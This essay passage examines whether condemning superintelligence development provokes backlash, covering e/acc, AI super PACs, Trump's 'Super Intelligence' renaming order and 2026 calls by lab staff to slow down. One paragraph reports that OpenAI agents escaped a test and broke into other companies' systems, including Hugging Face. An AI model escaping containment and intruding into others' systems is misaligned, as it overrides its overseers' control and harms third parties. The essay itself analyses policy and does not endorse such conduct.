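In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies wouldn't, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people initially signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. According to Asparouhova, e/acc supporters found it strange and disheartening that technologists were so timid about their own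 inventions.

The movement grew considerably in the following months. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organized a gathering of about 65 supporters, discovered it that May or June. Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and his manifesto in October. This growth could reflect a backlash against the letter, but interest in every opinion about AI was rising because ChatGPT had come out the previous November and GPT-4 a week or so before the letter. Groups demanding a pause grew at the same time. A weekly count of Twitter profiles with the label would show whether its growth sped up after the letter, but nobody seems to have published one.

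Provocation can also work in the other direction, with accelerationists unintentionally driving people to campaign for AI safety. In another audio chat that March, Grimes warned the e/acc founders that they were "freaking people out" and that frightened non-profits were pushing for regulation.

The angriest reaction came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, and e/acc supporters assumed they were trying to slow AI down. The entrepreneur Christian Lewis called the dismissal "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen posted "E/Acc!", and Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again.

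A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the board mainly worried that Altman was escaping its supervision. That source had reasons to defend the board, but other reporting also described complaints about Altman's honesty. The accelerationists were apparently furious about an attack that hadn't happened. A group that defines itself by an enemy can interpret an ordinary boardroom dispute as an attack by that enemy, and campaigners can't prevent this by choosing their words carefully.

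### What came first

Most of the beliefs behind e/acc are much older than any campaign to shame AI developers. Land was writing about capitalism and machine intelligence in the 1990s. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces the movement's subject matter to the extropian mailing lists, where technological optimists discussed nanotechnology, uploading minds to computers and settling space. In 2020, Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*, a call for Americans to build more of nearly everything.

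Bayeslord said the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people" and that he and Verdon had merely labelled them. His word isn't conclusive, because founders of a movement like to think that many people agreed with them all along. But Andreessen already called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" in the conversation of March 3, 2023, almost three weeks before the date on the pause letter.

The commercial interests also predate e/acc. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year. The software industry was resisting regulation long before then, which is why Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses.

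Given these dates, the public campaigns of 2023 and later can't have created accelerationism. But the safety movement is much older and may still have contributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute began to focus on the dangers of AI in 2005, and by 2022 the founders of e/acc had spent years reading people like him. Without effective altruists to mock, e/acc would have needed a different name and different jokes, and it might never have caught on.

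Asparouhova suggests that an older stigma was the cause. E/acc also appealed to technologists who had nothing to do with AI. She attributes this to public anger at the whole industry after the 2016 election, when tech workers who were used to being admired had to defend their employers to friends and family. Some of them repented and became critics of social media. Others turned to right-wing philosophy, to reviving economic growth, or to local politics in San Francisco.

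If she is right, stigma helped produce a counter-identity, but several years later and among people the critics didn't mainly have in mind. The same stigma also produced remorse, and she gives no figures for how many people reacted each way. The technology industry kept growing throughout, so neither reaction seems to have changed its size much.

### Arguing for AI and building it

The best-known members of e/acc mostly argued for frontier AI rather than building it. Verdon founded Extropic, a start-up that designs an unusual kind of computer chip. Tan and Andreessen are investors. Andreessen's firm has put money into several frontier developers, including OpenAI, but venture capitalists would very likely have invested in such an exciting industry even if nobody had antagonized them.

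Many of the people building the most capable models had publicly endorsed the fears that e/acc mocked. The chief executives of their companies had signed the 2023 declaration on extinction, and Anthropic's founders had close ties to effective altruism. Some engineers at these companies surely liked e/acc, and Altman publicly showed some interest in it, but there is no sign that any frontier developer depended on the movement for staff. Hendrycks thought e/acc made researchers feel better, but said that ideologies "don't really matter that much" compared with competition between companies.

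So e/acc probably added very little to *b* in the earlier formula through researchers. Any substantial addition would have to come through politics.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, wealthy supporters of AI launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

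Some of its donors have ties to e/acc. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Another was the investor Joe Lonsdale, who had interviewed Verdon on his podcast and whose blog, Lonsdale, calls e/acc a "counterforce" to the doomers.

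However, the political professionals who run the network don't use Beff Jezos's defiant language. Zac Moffatt, one of its two leaders, said in September 2026 that it stood for "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". Either the donors' defiance had faded or the professionals knew it would put voters off.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

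Bores's law doesn't ban superintelligence or call anyone wicked. If developers and their investors will spend $8 million to defeat the author of a fairly mild law, they would presumably have set up a super PAC even if nobody had tried to shame them. The timing supports this, since their super PAC, Leading the Future, started two months before the Statement on Superintelligence and a year before the Sanders-Casar bill. But it started after safety groups had backed a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, and after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. So the safety movement probably did help provoke it, by getting close to passing laws.

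Leading the Future spent a total of $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It was more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's roughly $10 million for the general election went to safe seats, where the money could hardly change the result.

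The network's riskier bets failed. The largest was in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans whom the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' success partly to anger about data centres.

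AI does not explain all these defeats. Democrats did well across the country, and several Republicans whom Public First had backed also lost. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But that question combined AI with data centres, which many voters disliked for other reasons.

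The donors' behaviour is more revealing. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. People who took pride in being hated might have given more. But the network still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will spend again in 2028.

These sums may also understate how much the donors' anger affected politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. In an informal Twitter poll a few years earlier, e/acc supporters had split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen has said that he turned to Trump in 2024 partly because Biden's officials told him they wanted a few large companies to control AI. He also objected to Biden's proposed tax on unrealized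 investment gains, which would have cost him a great deal, so it is hard to know how much of the money he gave because of AI.

### Trump, Vance and the "sleeping giant"

In September 2026 several people in the industry called for slower AI development, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an essay that Altman endorsed. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance rejected the idea. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, claimed that the "doomers" had "awakened a sleeping giant" and provoked a coalition of politicians, executives and ordinary citizens against them. By its account, Trump demanded a faster pace, and Vance suspected a "Trojan horse", a plan by the biggest companies to use safety as a pretext for shielding themselves from competition.

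Republicans had already been opposing AI regulation for some time. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made the Trojan horse argument 19 months early, warning his audience to be suspicious when a big established company asks for safety regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

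These earlier actions were partly a response to safety campaigners, who had influenced Biden's order, and a defender of the "awakening" claim could point to this. But in that case the administration was reacting to regulation, not condemnation. Amodei and Altman were not really shaming AI developers in September 2026, since they are AI developers themselves.

Condemnation might still have strengthened the administration's opposition. To show this, Dossier would need to name something that Trump did because of the September campaign and wasn't already planning, such as a new subsidy or the repeal of a rule, but it mostly quotes speeches. Its other examples include Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon. Both had a commercial interest in faster development regardless of any warning about extinction.

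Dossier's claim about ordinary citizens is the easiest to check, because there was an election about six weeks later. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, and some of the winners promised to investigate AI companies. Anger about data centres and Trump's unpopularity may explain most of that, but if the calls for a slowdown had roused a large public movement for faster AI, its candidates should have done better.

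## How danger and the word "superintelligence" became selling points

An engineer may find superintelligence glamorous without wanting to defy anyone. Suppose he reads that a machine could soon outthink the whole human race, and that whoever builds it may decide everybody's future. He might agree about the danger and still conclude that no other job matters as much. Unlike e/acc supporters, who needed opponents to mock, he would be drawn to the work because he believed what the opponents say.

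Softer language would therefore not deter him, and campaigners can hardly avoid talking about the technology's power, because that power is why they want a ban.

### Did warnings recruit the builders?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to someone who had spent most of two decades warning about the dangers of AI, but he was well placed to know why people started OpenAI.

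Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with money from Peter Thiel. Hassabis has said in interviews that he wanted an investor crazy enough to back an AGI company, and that he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Thiel's venture capital firm became DeepMind's first big investor.

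It is less clear that warnings gave any of these men their interest in AI. Hassabis had programmed computer games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, partly to learn how to build intelligent machines. Legg has traced his belief that AGI might arrive by about 2028 to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a mostly enthusiastic book. Without the summit, DeepMind might have found another investor a few months later or run out of money.

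Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, is a clearer case of a warning that brought in money. Yudkowsky's writings persuaded him in 2009 that AI was dangerous. He then invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He has said he wanted to influence how these companies handled safety and to displace investors who cared less about it. He has also worried publicly that backing careful developers increases the number of developers.

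OpenAI's founders left a fuller written record. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a superintelligent machine could escape human control and destroy humanity. Elon Musk recommended it that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he also recommended Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December.

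The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is the best first-hand evidence that fear of AI led people to build it. Altman thought somebody would build it and didn't trust the company that was ahead, but he didn't describe fascination or defiance. He was also trying to interest Musk, who was known to fear Google's lead, so he had a reason to put it that way. He had studied AI at university long before he read Bostrom. Ilya Sutskever, the founder with the strongest scientific record, had already helped build the neural network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. The warnings seem to have influenced the people who organized and paid for OpenAI more than the scientists they hired.

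These histories also leave out readers whom the warnings discouraged from working on AI, such as a student who finished *Superintelligence* and chose medicine. Other readers went into alignment research, some of it at frontier developers, so they are hard to classify as either deterred or attracted.

None of these warnings was a stigma, either. Bostrom didn't say that decent people should shun AI researchers. A reader could accept everything he wrote and still decide that he himself was the responsible person who ought to build superintelligence first. Miller's campaign attacks that belief by condemning safety-minded builders along with the rest. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI is therefore evidence of the danger of telling ambitious people that a technology is all-powerful and inevitable while leaving them an honourable way to build it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen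 if building it were no longer seen as honourable.

### Doom as a sales pitch

Some critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it impresses customers and investors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued this for years. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, she and three colleagues who had written a well-known paper with her on the harms of language models replied that the letter spread hype by presenting AI as a powerful mind. They also thought it distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. On this view, predicting extinction helps sell AI just as promising paradise does.

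The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case about Anthropic. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about dangers including rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because "the most consequential technology in history" alarms citizens but thrills investors. It also argues that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who really expects civilization to be in danger within a year or two.

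The seventeen days prove very little. Companies negotiate funding rounds of this size over weeks or months, and newspapers reported in early January that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $350 billion. Investors could also see that its revenue was growing rapidly. The complaint about modest remedies is stronger, but the article also says that a company that stopped would lose its staff to competitors while China carried on. Someone who believed that might be terrified and still propose only modest measures.

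The fears are also much older than the companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he had no product to sell. Executives could still have adopted an old and sincere worry because it was useful to them.

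Warnings have also created problems for the companies, helping to inspire a bill that would dissolve them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model because of safety concerns, which is hard to explain as marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. The prospectus is weaker evidence, since lawyers list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits.

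A sincere warning can still help to raise money. If superintelligence kills everyone, an investor dies whether or not he owned shares in the company that built it. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and expects $100 of AI shares to become $300 if he survives and $100 of bonds to become $105. The expected value is 0.9 × $300 = $270 for the shares and 0.9 × $105 = $94.50 for the bonds. The risk of extinction reduces both by the same proportion, so it gives him no reason to prefer the bonds unless he thinks his own money makes extinction more likely. A warning that AI could overpower governments may also persuade him that the shares will be worth more if he survives. A stigma would affect him differently, because he would have to live with it in the futures where he survives and gets rich.

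Researchers could test the sales-pitch theory by showing investors the same business plan with and without a warning about extinction, but nobody seems to have done it. Recruitment is harder to study because the pay is high enough to attract engineers who don't find danger glamorous. The New Republic reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees recently sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each.

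### Companies named for superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" has moved from philosophy books to company names. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and that June announced Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product". By April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product for sale. On June 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs, after months of offering rivals' researchers enormous sums. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team on November 6, 2025, under Suleyman, who had left DeepMind.

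The word "superintelligence" clearly didn't repel these companies' investors, but it is hard to know how much it attracted them. Sutskever could probably have raised billions whatever he called his company. The adjectives attached to the word are more informative. Sutskever promised *safe* superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote of *personal* superintelligence, and Suleyman said Microsoft would build a *humanist* kind that stayed under control. They seem to be selling the technology's power while trying to ease fears about its danger. If danger itself were the attraction, they would have had no reason to add reassuring words.

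Most of these names also predate the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025, so they can't be a backlash against it. Safe Superintelligence and Meta's division already existed, and Eddie Wu had presented Alibaba's roadmap on September 24. Alibaba had announced the investment behind the roadmap in February.

Microsoft's team came two weeks after the Statement, but a change in the company's contract with OpenAI explains the timing much better than irritation with a petition does. The contract had restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, and on October 28 the two companies announced a new agreement that removed the restriction. Suleyman's announcement of the team also expressed a lot of concern about keeping people in charge.

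### From "Artificial" to "Super"

The US government then gave the word to the whole technology. According to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă*, a Romanian news report, Trump had already suggested the name "supreme intelligence" in late 2025, but said then that the decision belonged to the industry. On September 19, 2026, he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". A day later he dropped "Supreme", which he said was losing because of its "relationship to the Supreme Court", as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*

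"Superior" won at least one of Trump's polls on renaming AI, but he told the United Nations on September 22 that the word would be "super". In the same speech, he promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*).

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 a week later, on September 29. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms, though agencies needn't rewrite old regulations or contracts. The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives accuracy as the reason for the change. It says modern systems no longer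 just imitate parts of human intelligence but "amplify human ingenuity", and that the new name captures their "limitless opportunities".

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The existing statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until about November 28, to send him a proposed new definition for Congress to consider. The adviser also had to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the old one. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and no one seems to have published it by early December.

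Trump has continued to promote the name much more forcefully than he did in the order. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Four days later he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", without naming a penalty. The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Meta and Musk had begun to use his term. Later that month he vowed to remove "Artificial Intelligence" from "all relevant documents, and everything else" (IBTimes UK, *Trump's Vow to Ban 'Artificial Intelligence' Draws Criticism*).

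His own officials were slower. By early November, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was asking companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres, and the National Institutes of Health had put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. But the Pentagon had announced an AI project under the old name the day after the order, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, still said "AI" in an interview on October 3. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which is the term for the thing that campaigners want to ban. These details are in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026)

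In late November Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial", and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule for listed companies would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. The commission hadn't announced any such rule, and Bream was still saying "artificial intelligence" on air the day after Trump's attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Fox News Host Shannon Bream Defies Trump on Air*.

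### Why Trump changed the name

The new name could be a reply to people who want to stigmatize superintelligence, proudly adopting their word as the programmers with munitions T-shirts did. The timing hints at this. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on September 3, and Roll Call was reporting on it the day after Trump's speech to the United Nations. In the week of his first poll, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence*. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development".

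But the word he supposedly reclaimed wasn't on his original list, which included "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme". Someone who wanted to annoy the opponents of superintelligence would probably have proposed that word from the start. Walker thought it was unclear whether he meant to invoke the existing concept, and the White House didn't immediately answer her question about it. The order doesn't mention machines that outdo people, or anyone who wants to ban them.

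Public distrust of AI is a better explanation for Trump's order. Hindustan Times and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times both say it was meant to repair the technology's image. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken from September 24 to 27, only 25% of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI and 58% disapproved. And 71% said they would be more inclined to support a candidate who favoured stricter safeguards. NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！*, a Taiwanese report that relays these figures from CNBC, notes that he scored worse on AI than on the economy or the war with Iran. The poll came out the day he signed the order, so it can't have been the cause, but his advisers had already warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. These are journalists' accounts of his motive; Trump himself has said only that "artificial" sounds fake and "super" is accurate.

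He also likes renaming things. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* lists the Gulf of America, Mount McKinley and, in August 2026, Lake America, formerly Lake Ontario. None of those places had a bad reputation to fix. If he did suggest "supreme intelligence" in late 2025, the idea also came before the quarrels of September 2026, though not necessarily before the Statement.

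So Trump probably had the idea out of habit and acted on it when AI became a political problem. There is little sign that a stigma against superintelligence influenced him. His choice may even be evidence that such a stigma barely exists. Hospitals renamed nuclear magnetic resonance imaging "MRI" because the word "nuclear" frightened patients. Trump, by contrast, tried to make a product sound better with a word that many experts associate with human extinction. He evidently didn't expect most voters to make that association.

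The name can't have helped much in the election, though five weeks was too short for a fair test. It also didn't address what people were complaining about, such as data centres raising their electricity bills. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected that the administration was renaming the technology and leaving companies to regulate themselves, even though they had said their own safeguards might not keep up.

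### A taboo without a word of its own

A taboo requires people to agree on what is forbidden, and a shared word makes that much easier. Everyone knows roughly what cannibalism is, for example. Until September 2026, people who knew the word "superintelligence" associated it with machines smarter than people. Now the US government also uses it for America.gov, a website that answers questions about public services and should later handle passport renewals, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A voter who knows the term only from that website would find a superintelligence ban with 20-year prison sentences absurd.

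This is more a problem of persuasion than of law, because a statute can define its own terms, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. Only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI, and a Democratic Congress seems unlikely to adopt Trump's. But a company could exploit the confusion by telling the public that campaigners want to ban "SI", meaning every chatbot and every program that reads medical scans. An executive who admits that he is building superintelligence could also claim that he is only using the word as the government does.

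The official usage may not last. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubts that the name will stick and thinks it exaggerates what current AI can do. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says in the same article that developers have "every interest" in such names but that this one is "just marketing". If they are right, the confusion will fade by the time Trump leaves office.

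The name could also hurt the industry. A new label usually picks up the reputation of the thing it describes, and AI's reputation is poor. Calling the surveillance of detainees "SI-powered" won't make people who dislike the detention centres like the term. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), points out that the word already evokes abundance to accelerationists and doomsday to people who agree with Yudkowsky. Trump may have introduced millions of people to a word that they will next see in a warning. But if they come to dislike it because of surveillance or electricity bills, they will be objecting to the wrong thing, and a developer could avoid their disapproval by building its own power station.

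Party loyalty is another risk. If saying "super intelligence" becomes a way to show support for Trump, his opponents may avoid the word, even though it is in the title of their own bill. This hasn't happened yet. Landes reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was still calling for a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" after the midterms. Her phrase also keeps the word "artificial", which Trump's order tries to abolish.

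Campaigners could also describe what they want to forbid instead of relying on the word "superintelligence", as ControlAI did when it defined superintelligence by its ability to escape human oversight. A description is harder to rename, but also harder to fit into a slogan. A survey could show whether this change is necessary by asking two random groups whether building superintelligence is shameful, with only one group reading about the executive order first. If that group condemned it less often, the order would have weakened the taboo, whether or not Trump meant it to.

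## Is the backlash larger than the deterrent?

A taboo on superintelligence would increase development only if *b*, the effort it provokes, were larger than *d*, the effort it deters. Both are hard to observe, but opposition to AI grew a lot in 2026, and the response from researchers and investors gives a rough idea of how large each might be.

### Employees who wanted the option to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (akrolsmir, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

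The signatories weren't refusing to work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of one later. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so most signatories weren't defying their employers either.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, or 4% overall. The overall share is close to that of Google employees who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, but those employees demanded that Google give up a contract.

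Boaz Barak and Joe Carlsmith both signed. Miller's campaign had condemned people in Barak's job, and Elmore had called Carlsmith a sellout, so if condemnation makes people defiant, we would expect to see it in these two. The condemnation evidently didn't stop them from publicly supporting preparations for a slowdown. It may not have persuaded them either, since both had worried about AI for years.

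Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others may have worried about what people would think of them for being cautious. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed openly and then reassured "my accelerationist followers" with a promise to fight any permanent pause. If there were a taboo on building superintelligence, employees would be making excuses for their jobs rather than for wanting to be able to slow down, as McCoy did.

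### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the statement, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. X counts repeat views, so the number of people who saw it may be much lower.

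Coxon also gave up a lot of money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. He would have received his around November, when Anthropic went public. He kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, so he wasn't risking poverty, but few people give up that much money when they could have it by waiting two months.

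Coxon resigned because of the danger and the pressure to race, which he thought would lead companies to cut corners. He didn't say that friends had shunned him or that he was embarrassed to tell people where he worked. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect, but he didn't resign with Coxon.

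One resignation hardly affects *d* directly. Coxon was one of about 5,600 people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, or 0.02%, and Anthropic could hire someone else. He may have had a far larger effect through people who read his post and decided not to apply, but they are hard to count. A survey asking computer science students which employers they had ruled out, and why, would be better evidence than view counts on X.

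### The chief executives' change of mind

A few days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive also called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian governments. He didn't propose to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

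Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but Musk had a reservation. He thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies did only that, they would seem to be slowing down while putting as much effort into development as before.

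In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when he was new to the field he faced the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depended on who built AI and how. A stigma on the whole field would be meant to change that answer, which he evidently still gives.

Amodei also said that many people chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they told the companies they had turned down why, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may mention such practices to seem like a good fit. But if Amodei is right, disapproval of careless companies mostly moves researchers to more careful ones rather than out of the industry.

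### Fear, accidents, law or shame

A researcher who thinks superintelligence may kill her children would have a reason to quit even if everyone she knew admired her work. Stigma deters her only to the extent that she cares what others think. Accidents and the threat of prison can also deter people, so campaigners for a taboo shouldn't credit shaming whenever someone slows down.

The timing suggests that accidents did more than shame did to make AI companies want to slow down. On July 21, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own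 training. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the same breach and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The Statement on Superintelligence had by then been public for nine months without prompting a similar response from the companies.

Condemnation may still have made people quicker to see the breach as a warning. A company whose software breaks into another company would normally blame a bug. But people had been hearing for years that AI might escape human control. Fear and stigma also reinforce each other, because fear motivates most people who want to shame AI developers.

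The opponents of a slowdown weren't reacting to shame either, since Amodei hadn't shamed anyone when he proposed one. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Their refusal is better evidence of rivalry than of backlash.

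### Pay and spending

Pay for AI researchers was rising very fast before most of this happened. Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Stigma can raise wages, as the Swiss studies found, but so can competition among several rich companies for a few hundred people. To measure stigma's effect on pay, an economist would need to compare what the same people are offered for work on superintelligence and for equally difficult work that nobody condemns.

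High pay also weakens the deterrent, because someone who could pay off a mortgage by staying another year will put up with a lot of disapproval from friends and family. Anthropic's stock market listing was expected to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

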